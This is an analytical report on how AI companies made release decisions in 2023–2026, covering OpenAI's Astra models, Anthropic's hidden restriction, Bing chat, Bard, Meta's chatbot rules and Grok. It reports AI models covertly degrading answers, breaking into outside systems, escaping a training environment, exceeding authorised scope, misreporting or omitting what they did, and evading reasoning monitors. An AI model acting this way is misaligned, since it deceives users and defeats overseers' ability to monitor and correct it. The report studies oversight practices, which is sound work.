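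Fable 5 also had a restriction that applied without notice to the user. If someone asked for help building highly capable AI, such as designing the systems used to train it, the model gave a deliberately worse answer. According to *Behold Mythos!*, Anthropic described the methods in the system card, a long technical document, and they included altering the user's request and adjusting the model's internal workings.

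Developers and researchers were furious. Dean W. Ball, an AI policy analyst, called it "shockingly hostile" to degrade the model's work without telling the user. A researcher could have mistaken a deliberately weakened answer for the model's best and abandoned a good idea or relied on faulty code. Anthropic quickly changed the restriction so that these requests, too, led to a refusal or a weaker model, with a notice in either case.

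Secrecy can be defended on safety grounds, because a user who does not know about a restriction will not try to get around it. But Anthropic did not think the model could dramatically accelerate research, so its threshold for that danger does not explain the restriction. The company also had a commercial reason for the restriction, because the people most affected included developers who might build competing models. *Behold Mythos!* compared the restriction to Microsoft forbidding people to use Windows to write software that competes with Microsoft's.

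After customers complained, Anthropic agreed to tell users about the restriction but did not remove it. The complaints changed this decision faster than any documented objection from inside Anthropic has changed a release. The concession was small, since telling users required no delay and left Anthropic free to decide what the model would help them build.

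## OpenAI's Astra models: a pause, a release and a cancellation

Anthropic's policy had no threshold for hacking when the company restricted Claude Mythos in April 2026, but OpenAI's Preparedness Framework had two. In August, OpenAI could no longer rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the higher one. It held Astra back for about four weeks before releasing it. In late September it cancelled the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, shortly before the planned launch, and in November it released GPT-6.2 Astra. The dates are unusually clear because OpenAI explained several of these decisions as it made them, but almost every explanation comes from the company itself.

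### Revisions of the Preparedness Framework

OpenAI adopted its first framework on December 18, 2023. According to AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, the rules limited a model's release or further development based on its risk level. Release decisions used the risk score after safeguards.

In April 2025 OpenAI began to judge models and safeguards separately. A model rated High or Critical now keeps that rating however well the company protects it, and staff have to show in a Safeguards Report that the remaining risk is low enough. This describes models more accurately, since a filter doesn't make a model worse at hacking. But the framework sets no numerical limit for acceptable risk, so a release depends on whether OpenAI's leaders find the safeguards sufficient.

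The 2025 version also introduced the clause that lets OpenAI adjust its requirements after a rival's careless release. OpenAI promised to check "rigorously" before doing so, AI News reported. The clause has not really been tested. OpenAI did not cite it in its posts about Astra, and it could not easily have pointed to a careless rival, because Anthropic had put classifiers on Claude Fable 5 before selling it to the public.

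On August 18, 2026, OpenAI announced another revision of its rules in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. The existing rules mostly concern what a model can do and what the company must check before deployment, but the Hugging Face break-in had happened during testing, before OpenAI had rated any model Critical. The company said the new version would cover safeguards in training as well as deployment. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, went further and argued that developers should have to document their safety measures before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores. OpenAI hopes these documents will eventually resemble the "safety cases" used in aviation and nuclear power, which are structured arguments from evidence that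 a risk is acceptable.

These plans would add requirements, whereas Anthropic's version 3.0 withdrew a promise to pause. The current framework's top level is Critical, so a later model can be much better at hacking than Astra without triggering any new requirement. The new framework will need to fill that gap.

### From the Hugging Face break-in to the release

After its test models compromised Hugging Face's systems in July, OpenAI stopped the research jobs in which frontier models could run code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited way to run code and then reviewed the jobs one by one. It also paused reinforcement learning, including some of Astra's training, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Other research and product work continued, Fortune (2026) reported.

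OpenAI says Astra was not involved in the break-in. The company was already slowing its research when Astra's test results came in. Michael Dalton, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, said at a security conference in the first week of August that the company had started "consciously slowing down research to enhance security", according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

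The finding OpenAI announced on August 7 concerned its Critical threshold for hacking, which a model reaches if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that it can find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected, important systems and build working attacks on them, at every level of severity, without human help. The second is that it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal. OpenAI had not shown that Astra could do either, but it considered its uncertainty sufficient reason to act. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring all of the model's work as an agent, including in training. It also voluntarily told the White House about the delay.

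On August 18, OpenAI disclosed the two-week pause and said that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. It also described its new monitoring, in which detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every step and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. These examine the model's reasoning and actions. For the most serious alarms, the system pages staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Before the break-in, OpenAI had not monitored all the training and testing in which models used tools.

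OpenAI estimated that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power used by the work it covers. Outside experts told Fortune that the computing needed to investigate the break-in probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. These are modest sums for a company of OpenAI's size, and the delay to research may have cost it more.

OpenAI restarted the large run on August 28. In a September 1 post, it confirmed that Astra met the Critical threshold and announced that the safeguards were good enough for release. Two days later it released the model as GPT-6 Astra, 27 days after the first warning. The release did not depend on the restarted run, which was for future versions of Astra.

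OpenAI first released GPT-6 Astra to organisations in its Daybreak programme, and paying ChatGPT customers and developers were to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI limited the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. Anthropic had divided its customers in much the same way with Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5.

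### The evidence for releasing Astra

Nobody disputed that Astra was very capable at hacking. It scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra's training data might have included some of the answers, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did far better on it than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws. In separate expert-led tests, Astra broke out of a well-protected browser and took full control of a well-protected operating system.

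The case for release therefore depended on the safeguards, which had to prevent people from misusing the model and the model from acting harmfully on its own. On misuse, OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of disallowed hacking requests in a set of jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

A refusal rate can look safer than it is, because an attacker can try again. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts would be

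1 − *r*ⁿ,

where *r* is the refusal rate. With *r* = 0.915, an attacker who tried ten times would succeed about 59% of the time. With GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of 0.59, success would be nearly certain. Real attempts are not independent, since attackers learn from failures and a model that refuses one trick will often refuse similar ones. The calculation also leaves out OpenAI's other protections, such as classifiers and stricter limits for suspicious accounts. Still, it shows why the company could not rely on refusals alone.

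The comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol probably overstates Astra's advantage. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that the company designed its fixed set of jailbreak prompts to defeat earlier models, so it expected those models to do badly. To check that Astra had not merely learned to resist familiar attacks, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacking model it had not used to create training data.

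OpenAI tested whether the model would act dangerously on its own, using a test inspired by the Hugging Face break-in. It gave models extremely hard or impossible hacking tasks and placed a decoy target, or "honeypot", in the surrounding systems that they could try to attack instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to attack the decoy in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra also received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour.

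Six days after the release, OpenAI revised the system card to explain how the honeypot test related to Astra's training and to the break-in. It added that the absence of observed failures did not show that the model was reliable elsewhere, and that readers should take Astra's awareness of being tested into account when interpreting the results. A model may behave well only because it recognises that it is being tested. The results still have some value, but customers deciding on September 3 whether to use Astra did not have these caveats.

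Monitoring was supposed to catch whatever the alignment tests missed, but Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor. OpenAI's monitors rely partly on the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers or acts. OpenAI reported in its *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of the release, that Astra had more control over this reasoning and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected, and it could sometimes carry out sabotage undetected.

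OpenAI answered that the failures occurred mostly when testers told the model to hide, and that in other tests Astra broke security rules less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also seemed to struggle to conceal the reasoning it needs for complex tasks, which would make the most ambitious sabotage harder to hide. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, told reporters that OpenAI would have to strengthen its monitoring, perhaps by looking more at a model's internal activity.

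But the two weaknesses make each other worse. OpenAI needs the monitors to find out whether Astra behaves well only when it suspects a test, but if the monitors can miss hidden reasoning, OpenAI has to trust those same tests. The framework sets capability thresholds for hacking but no limit on how much harder a model's reasoning may become to monitor, so the decline in monitorability did not by itself block the release. OpenAI's leaders had to judge whether better behaviour made up for that decline, and the company has not published a standard for that judgement.

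### The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI paused training again on September 25, hours after disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching US government websites over the summer (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). In one case, agents found public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards.

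TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that OpenAI also linked the pause to a separate incident, the escape of an internal research model from a restricted training environment on September 20. The company announced the broader pause five days after the escape but hours after the embarrassing disclosure. That timing is consistent with a response to public pressure, although OpenAI may also have needed those days to understand what had happened.

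Three days later, on September 28, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, and the company confirmed it. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reported that the model had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within the scope its user had authorised and one of whether it accurately reported what it had done. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reported that the model had gone beyond its task without checking back for further directions.

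NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026), an Associated Press story, attributes the decision to concerns voiced by OpenAI's researchers. The researchers' names and the date they first raised the problem are not public. OpenAI had planned to put the model into ChatGPT and Codex in October, according to The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026), so the launch was less than five weeks away and may have been only days away.

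The model's faults were closely related to its main selling point. OpenAI expected GPT-6.1 Astra to handle longer tasks with less human help, which required it to keep going when it met an obstacle. Jain said the model had become more persistent, and that the company had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour. An agent that never gives up may treat a security restriction as another obstacle. Filtering users' requests would do little to prevent this, since the user may have asked for something harmless.

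OpenAI cancelled only one model in the generation. It published the *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) for a different model, GPT-6.1 Terra, on October 26, and by mid-November it was also selling GPT-6.1 Sol.

### GPT-6.2 Astra in November

On November 17, 50 days after the cancellation, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra to paying ChatGPT users and developers (Rojas, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, 2026). Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) reports that, on a test of professional work, the model beat GPT-6 Astra by 5.2 points at less than a third of the cost, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points at 5% of the cost.

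OpenAI rated the model Critical for hacking and High for biological and chemical weapons. It was also the company's first externally released model to reach the High threshold for AI self-improvement. OpenAI wrote that it had applied its strongest safeguards yet.

The blog post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews OpenAI's system card for the new model. OpenAI found that the model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. It also showed more awareness of being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading the monitors that read its reasoning. OpenAI also found the model easier to jailbreak, and adjusted which high-risk requests it would refuse.

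OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1 Astra partly because it reported its actions less accurately than GPT-6 Astra, and these findings show that GPT-6.2 Astra also did worse than GPT-6 Astra on a closely related measure. The two decisions may still be consistent. GPT-6.1 Astra may have done much worse, or lied about what it had done where GPT-6.2 Astra only left things out, and it also exceeded its authority. But OpenAI has not published scores that would let outsiders compare the two models, or said how far honesty must decline to block a release. Without this information, it is hard to tell whether the November model met the standard applied to GPT-6.1 Astra or OpenAI changed the standard.

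Mowshowitz thinks that even unchanged alignment scores are bad news. He argues that tests become more misleading as models get better at recognising them, so a model with the same score as its predecessor is probably less safe. OpenAI's findings support the first part of this argument. The conclusion is less certain, because a model can recognise a test and still behave the same way outside it. Mowshowitz credited OpenAI with stating plainly that the model had crossed the self-improvement threshold, but he doubted that the company's precautions would be enough if the danger were serious.

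### Whether the rules made the difference

The framework did not require every step that OpenAI took.

| Decision | What the written rules required | Other pressures at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Two-week training pause after the July break-in | No pause, since OpenAI had rated no model Critical | The break-in and the publicity about it |
| Restrictions on Astra from August 7 | Safeguards during development if the model was Critical | The same incident, and lawmakers' concern |
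| Release of GPT-6 Astra on September 3 | Safeguards that OpenAI judged sufficient | New models from three competitors that week |
| Cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra on September 28 | No threshold for deception, but a Critical model needs safeguards against its own misbehaviour | The second training pause and a White House meeting |
| Release of GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17 | Safeguards that OpenAI judged sufficient | Competition with Anthropic, and a gap left by GPT-6.1 Astra |

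The two-week pause is the clearest case of an incident forcing a decision. OpenAI wrote that it had paused training after the break-in to strengthen its systems. At that point, it had not yet reached its finding about Astra. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported that the company insisted its new measures were not simply a reaction to the breach. That is a fair description of the changes as a whole, but the pause that began them was a reaction to the breach.

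The rules deserve more credit for what happened on August 7. OpenAI had written years earlier that a Critical model needed protection during development, and it restricted work on Astra within a day of finding that it could no longer rule out that level. It accepted this setback while Anthropic was insisting, Axios reported, that its own safety measures were good enough to carry on. OpenAI also acted without proof that the model was dangerous, putting the burden of proof on those who wanted to continue. In April 2025, by contrast, it had launched the flattering ChatGPT update despite testers' doubts because no score supported them.

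Still, the break-in makes it hard to know what effect the threshold would have had on its own. OpenAI was already rebuilding its security and had just seen what weaker models could do outside their test environment. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic, which had no threshold for hacking, had also paused some training by early September after its own models broke into outside systems. An incident can therefore lead a company to pause without a written threshold. At OpenAI, the threshold led to an earlier response to Astra itself, which had not been involved in any break-in, and to a public explanation against which outsiders could judge the release.

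OpenAI also faced strong outside pressure in August. American lawmakers were stepping up work on an "AI Kill Switch" bill after incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), an article posted by Rep. Lieu's office. Both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to go public, which gave them reasons both to avoid a scandal and to keep releasing models. A visible delay could help OpenAI's reputation, but a company concerned only with appearances would have had little reason to disclose that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor. Gonzales (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra*, describes that admission as a main source of the controversy over the release.

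Competition may have influenced when the delay ended. OpenAI released Astra two days after declaring the safeguards sufficient, in the same week that Anthropic, Meta and Google announced updates to their leading models. No public message or testimony shows that anyone shortened the safety work because of competition. But the framework's test for whether safeguards are sufficient is loose enough that OpenAI could have done so without breaking a rule.

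The cancellation is better evidence than the August delay that internal review works. Researchers objected, with test results to support them, and the company gave up a flagship model it had planned to launch within weeks. No other public case at OpenAI shows safety staff stopping a major model so late. The framework has no threshold for dishonesty, so someone at OpenAI had to decide that the decline was too large. That decision can still count as applying the framework if GPT-6.1 Astra was Critical for hacking, as the versions before and after it were, because OpenAI had said such models needed a very high standard of alignment.

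The circumstances were also unusually favourable to the objectors. GPT-6 Astra had been on sale for less than four weeks, so customers already had a powerful new model, and OpenAI could offer smaller GPT-6.1 models while it worked on the next Astra. GPT-6.1 Astra's main fault was going beyond its instructions, the same behaviour that OpenAI had just had to explain to federal agencies. The next day Altman was due to speak at OpenAI's developer conference, and Greg Brockman was expected at a White House meeting on AI. Releasing the model in October and then reporting another incident would have been very damaging. The fault also made the model a worse product as well as a more dangerous one, because customers have reason to complain about an agent that exceeds its authority and gives a false account of what it did.

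Knowing when the researchers first objected would help separate these explanations. If the researchers objected and prevailed before the escape on September 20, the review process probably stopped the model. If executives had kept the October launch despite the test results and changed their minds only after the second training pause, the incidents mattered more. Having a replacement available could have made either decision easier, but the two regressions, unlike the replacement, can explain why OpenAI singled out GPT-6.1 Astra and kept selling its predecessor.

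### The board committee's part

The Safety and Security Committee had the power to halt any of these releases, but its role in each decision is unknown. OpenAI did not mention the committee when it announced the two-week pause or when it declared Astra's safeguards sufficient. Jain publicly explained the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra, and according to the accounts, researchers raised the problem. No public record shows the committee approving or questioning the release of GPT-6.2 Astra.

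Kolter testified in May 2026, before the first of these events, so the two delays he described under oath cannot be among them. OpenAI had not publicised those delays when they happened, which is a reason not to read too much into its silence here. The committee may have asked for some of the extra work on Astra, or executives may have decided everything and told the committee afterwards, since the framework allows for both.

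## Releases at Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI

Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI have neither a controlling nonprofit like OpenAI's nor trustees like Anthropic's. Their executives answer to a board of directors, which answers to shareholders. If a controlling nonprofit or trustees improve release decisions, these four companies should be worse than OpenAI and Anthropic at handling warnings from their own staff.

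The comparison is imperfect, because the best-documented disputes at the four companies mostly concern ordinary product harms. A chatbot that insults users or undresses strangers in photographs can hurt many people, but not on the scale of the mass deaths and enormous losses that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers. Microsoft's Bing chat and Google's Bard also came out about six months before Anthropic published the first safety framework, so neither company had its own framework to apply. These cases are evidence of how executives treat warnings, but not of whether companies keep to their safety thresholds. Only a dispute over the safety documentation for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro bears directly on the more extreme dangers.

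### Bing chat

Microsoft unveiled a chatbot in its Bing search engine on February 7, 2023, and opened it to a limited group of users. The previous spring, its ethicists had written in several documents that the technology could flood Facebook groups with disinformation and weaken people's critical thinking, according to The New York Times' *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*, which drew on internal documents and interviews with 15 current and former employees of Microsoft and Google. Some staff thought a search engine was an especially bad place for a chatbot that made things up.

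Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, decided over the summer of 2022 that the technology was ready and pushed every product team to adopt it. In October the company moved most members of its Ethics and Society team to other groups, and it laid off the rest in mid-March 2023, after the launch. Natasha Crampton, who led Microsoft's work on responsible AI, replied that hundreds of employees still worked on ethics and that experts from across the company had worked on Bing.

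OpenAI warned Microsoft early in 2023 against rushing GPT-4 into Bing without more training, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly warned Microsoft about rushing GPT-4 integration into Bing*.

The most specific warnings came from users. Microsoft had been testing the chatbot in India, at one stage with GPT-4 and without the Deployment Safety Board's approval. Matsakis (2023) found complaints posted on a Microsoft forum the year before the launch, in *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft’s rogue chatbot ‘Sydney’*. The chatbot had told one user that she was "irrelevant and doomed". Another user wrote that Microsoft should remove it or fix it completely. The customer service representative who replied did not seem to know which product the users meant.

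Mikhail Parakhin, who ran Microsoft's web services, wrote after the launch that the chatbot had run in several markets for a year with "literally zero negative feedback of this type". He later acknowledged that his team had missed some cases. It isn't publicly known whether Nadella had heard of any. Matsakis thought executives could be forgiven for overlooking a few forum posts, but not for being surprised. Microsoft had withdrawn another chatbot, Tay, within a day of its launch in 2016 after it began posting racist messages.

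Within days of the Bing launch, the chatbot was arguing with people and had urged a New York Times columnist to leave his marriage. Microsoft wrote in *The new Bing & Edge*, a blog post about the first week, that conversations of 15 or more questions could lead to replies in a tone it had not intended. It also reported that 71% of users' ratings of the AI-written answers were a thumbs-up. Those ratings mostly came from people using Bing to search, so they were weak evidence of how the chatbot behaved in long conversations.

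On February 17, ten days after the unveiling, Microsoft limited users to five questions per conversation and 50 per day, according to TechHQ's *ChatGPT*. Microsoft said that most people found their answers within five exchanges and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages, so the cap could remove the worst behaviour without affecting most users. The next week it began to loosen the limits because users wanted longer chats back.

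When it announced that change, Microsoft wrote that its internal testing would not typically find such long conversations, and that finding them was the purpose of a public preview. OpenAI makes the same argument for iterative deployment, but it is weak here. Long conversations are rare among ordinary users, but a tester can produce one by continuing to type. Microsoft had also already run a public trial in India, where users had reported hostile replies. Releasing a product early to learn from its failures only works if someone reads the complaints and passes them to the people planning the next release.

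### Bard

Google was more cautious than Microsoft until ChatGPT succeeded. In 2020 it announced Meena, a chatbot similar to ChatGPT, and then judged it too risky to release, three people told The New York Times. In December 2022, after ChatGPT's success, Google's leaders declared a "code red". Employees said the leaders believed the public would forgive a product's faults if the company called it an experiment. Kent Walker, Google's top lawyer, told a council of research and safety executives that Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, was pushing hard for a release.

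Jen Gennai directed the Responsible Innovation group, which reviewed products against Google's AI principles. Google scored each product's readiness for launch in several categories. Bloomberg's *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023) reports that Gennai told her group in December that some scores could be lower than before. She said products still needed 100% on child safety, but "80, 85 percent, or something" might be enough on fairness, which meant avoiding bias.

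Before the launch, Google asked employees to try its new chatbot, Bard. One called it "a pathological liar". Another said its advice on landing a plane would regularly lead to a crash, and a third said its answers about scuba diving could kill someone. In February an employee posted an internal message that began "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch". Nearly 7,000 people viewed it.

In March two reviewers in Gennai's group submitted a risk evaluation and recommended blocking Bard's release. Two people told The New York Times that Gennai removed the recommendation and played down the severity of the risks. Bloomberg's sources also said she had overruled the evaluation. Google opened Bard to some users on March 21.

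Gennai disputed parts of this. She told The New York Times that because Bard was an experiment, reviewers were not supposed to say whether to proceed. She said she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and added risks the reviewers had left out. She told Bloomberg that the decision was not hers alone, because she had sent the resulting analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business, who approved a limited launch with stronger safeguards and disclaimers. Google said it had released Bard only as a limited experiment because of the internal debates.

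Her replies do not contradict the main allegation. If she removed the recommendation, the senior leaders received a list of dangers without the conclusion of the two people who had studied them most closely. Readers can mistake a long list of risks for thorough preparation, but they are unlikely to misread "do not launch." The officials who approved the Challenger launch had not heard the engineers' conclusion either, but Google's leaders had less excuse because thousands of employees had seen the February message.

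Google's explanation is plausible but incomplete. The objections may have made the first release smaller, though they did not stop or delay it. Some employees also believed that Bard was safer than competing chatbots. Others told Bloomberg that speaking up had become futile and managers had told ethics staff not to get in the way of AI products.

Bard is good evidence that competition decides releases. Google had the same chief executive and owners when it held back Meena as when it released Bard. The technology and the methods of filtering it had improved in the meantime, but both employees and executives dated the change in Google's approach to ChatGPT's launch. Google's reviewers still wrote evaluations after the code red, but the process for an experiment no longer included their opinion on whether to launch it.

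### The missing report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google used a similar label two years later. On March 25, 2025, it made Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental available free to anyone without publishing any information about safety testing, according to a timeline in *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises* by PauseAI, a group that campaigns against the development of more powerful AI. Google had called the model its most capable yet. In early April, Google's head of product for Gemini told TechCrunch that the company had not published a model card, its equivalent of a system card, because it considered the release experimental.

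Fortune (2025) reported that critics saw this as a breach of two public commitments, one made at a White House meeting in July 2023 and the other at an international summit in 2024. About three weeks after the launch, Google published a six-page card, which one AI governance expert called "meager" and "worrisome". A company spokesperson told Fortune that it was "inaccurate" to suggest Google had broken its commitments, and said a fuller technical report would follow when the final version came out.

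In August, British lawmakers wrote to Google DeepMind and called the delay "a troubling breach of trust", Fortune (2025) reported. A Google DeepMind spokesperson told TIME that the company was keeping its commitments and that outside testers, including the British government's AI Security Institute, had checked Gemini 2.5.

The dispute is about Google publishing the model card late, which does not show that it skipped any tests or released a dangerous model. Outsiders would look in the card for the results of tests for dangerous abilities. Without it, for three weeks anyone could use the model, but nobody outside Google could assess the company's reasons for thinking it safe. Publishing the results later can inform the next release, but it is too late for outsiders to use them to object before this one.

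Google's "experimental" label limited what reviewers could recommend about Bard and delayed the safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google chose the label itself to describe its plans for the product, not how many people could use it. Someone misusing a model gets the same help from a free experimental version as from a finished one. Anthropic's policy had a similar gap in 2026, when people disagreed about whether giving Claude Mythos Preview to selected customers counted as public deployment.

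By July 2026 Google's most powerful planned model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, was months late, but apparently not for safety reasons. In Axios' *Google's slump in AI race driven in part by low morale* (2026), half a dozen current and former Google DeepMind employees partly blamed exhaustion at being behind competitors and anger over a Pentagon contract. Google denied that morale was holding back its models. That month it released several smaller models, and Demis Hassabis published a new AI safety framework. If a company has no public review process like OpenAI's, outsiders may mistake a delay caused by trouble with a model for caution about its risks.

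### Meta's rules for its chatbots

Meta's best-documented decision was about how its chatbots could behave after release. In August 2025 Reuters revealed an internal document, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", which set out what the chatbots on Facebook, WhatsApp and Instagram could generate. The document allowed them to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children, give false medical information, and help users argue that Black people are less intelligent than white people.

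Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the rules. Meta confirmed the document was genuine and, after Reuters asked about it, deleted the passages that allowed flirting and romantic role-play with children. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesperson, said such content was "inconsistent with our policies", according to The Decoder. Meta later blocked its chatbots from discussing self-harm or romance with teenagers.

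Meta called the passages a mistake, US Senator Markey noted in a letter asking the company to keep minors away from its chatbots altogether. He had warned Meta about the dangers to minors in 2023. A simple oversight is hard to believe, because someone had evidently thought about where to draw the line. The same rules forbade chatbots to describe children under 13 as sexually desirable.

It seems more likely that each department relied on the others. The document was more than 200 pages long. A lawyer would look for content that broke the law, and an engineer for rules that the software could not follow. Each might have assumed that someone else was responsible for a doubtful passage on children. If so, four sets of approvals could provide little more protection than one. Nobody outside Meta knows how closely any of the approvers read the document.

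Mark Zuckerberg may have influenced Meta's chatbot rules indirectly. *Meta backtracks on rules letting chatbots be creepy to kids*, which cites Reuters, reports that he told staff to make the chatbots as engaging as possible after more cautious designs had seemed "boring". Meta would not comment on his role in the rules. Such an instruction gives the employees who write the rules a reason to permit borderline cases, though it is very different from approving romantic conversations with children.

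No employee is publicly known to have objected to these passages. Unlike Bard's reviewers, who objected and were overruled, Meta's reviewers approved the conduct that the company later disowned. When reviewers approve, there are no resignations or angry messages for reporters to find, and the public learned of the rules only because Reuters obtained the document.

### Grok and photographs of real people

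xAI's chatbot, Grok, is part of X, Musk's social network. In December 2025 xAI added its image-editing tools to X, so that anyone with an account could reply to a photograph and ask Grok to change it. From late December users asked it to undress real people, mostly women and in some cases children, and Grok posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, estimated that it produced 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, put the number of images of women at 1.8 million or more.

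The nonprofit estimated that fewer than one in a hundred of the sexualised images appeared to show a child, which still amounted to one every 41 seconds. At this volume, even safeguards that rarely failed would have let through many illegal images, and Grok's failed more often than that.

*Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, a Washington Post investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, cites two people who said that safety teams at X had repeatedly warned management that the AI tools could let users make sexual images of children or celebrities. A person who worked on Grok's image generator had often seen requests to undress people since the spring of 2025 and estimated that Grok complied about 90% of the time. In June a post on X about the problem received more than 27 million views. X's usual filters compared images with a database of known illegal ones, so they could not recognise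 a picture that Grok had just created.

Few people could have acted on these warnings. For most of 2025 xAI's safety team had two or three members, and its job was to prevent major harms such as cyberweapons. Staff at X who were worried about images struggled to find out which xAI team to contact. xAI's acceptable use policy prohibited pornographic depictions of real people and the sexualisation of children, but Grok did not enforce it.

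Musk reportedly wanted fewer restrictions. Gold reports in *Elon Musk’s xAI under fire for failing to rein in ‘digital undressing’* that a source told CNN Musk had been unhappy about "over-censoring" for a long time. The source said that at a meeting in the weeks before the scandal, he "was really unhappy" about limits on Grok's image and video generator. A second source said that staff had consistently raised concerns about inappropriate content, including to Musk. Around the time of the meeting, three employees with safety responsibilities, Vincent Stark, Norman Mu and Alex Chen, announced that they were leaving, though the timing alone does not show that the meeting was the reason.

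The account of the meeting comes from one unnamed person, but Musk's public conduct is consistent with it. In August 2025 he defended Grok's "spicy mode" by saying that such features had helped earlier technologies succeed. When users began requesting bikini pictures, he reposted some that showed himself and others. Siddiqui and colleagues also report that he promoted a new measure of success inside xAI, the number of seconds people spent talking to Grok. It is not publicly known who approved adding the editing tools to X.

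xAI answered CNN's questions with an automated message reading "Legacy Media Lies". Musk said that he was "not aware of any naked underage images" and that Grok refused to produce anything illegal, apart from unexpected results of hacking, which the company fixed at once. His denial covered only nudity, whereas the researchers had counted sexualised images, many of which showed people in underwear or bikinis. AI Forensics, a European nonprofit, found that 53% of the Grok images of people in its sample showed them in minimal clothing.

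The technology to prevent much of this existed. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told CNN that a company can scan an image for children and make the model more cautious when it finds one. He added that such checks slow the product down, use more computing power and sometimes block harmless requests. Anthropic accepted similar drawbacks when it put classifiers on Claude Opus 4.

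On January 1 an xAI employee wrote that the team was looking into tighter safeguards. On January 9 the company restricted image generation on X to paying users, although the separate Grok app remained free, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026). Critics said xAI was now charging for the abuse. On January 14 xAI announced that it had blocked all users, including paying ones, from using Grok on X to edit pictures of real people into revealing clothing, Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) reported. The Washington Post found that Americans could still make such images in the Grok app.

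xAI does not seem to have lost users over the scandal. Grok's average daily downloads between January 1 and 19 were 72% higher than in the same part of December, and Musk boasted about its rise in the app rankings. xAI did start recruiting more safety staff, but months later WIRED magazine tested Grok and found that it still produced sexualised deepfakes of famous women, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*. ChatGPT, Claude and Meta AI blocked the same prompts, while Google's Gemini refused one and complied with another.

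### Founders and hired executives

Musk controls xAI, a former public benefit corporation that now belongs to his company SpaceX, and Zuckerberg controls Meta, so neither has to fear that shareholders will replace him after a scandal. Microsoft has no controlling shareholder, and its board could dismiss Nadella. Alphabet falls between these cases because its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together hold a majority of the votes, but other investors own most of the shares and a hired chief executive runs the company.

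Founder control cannot explain why companies release products over objections, since hired executives at Microsoft and Google did so too. It also did not clearly determine how fast a company corrected itself. Microsoft limited Bing chat in ten days, and Meta, which its founder controls, deleted its rules within weeks of hearing from Reuters.

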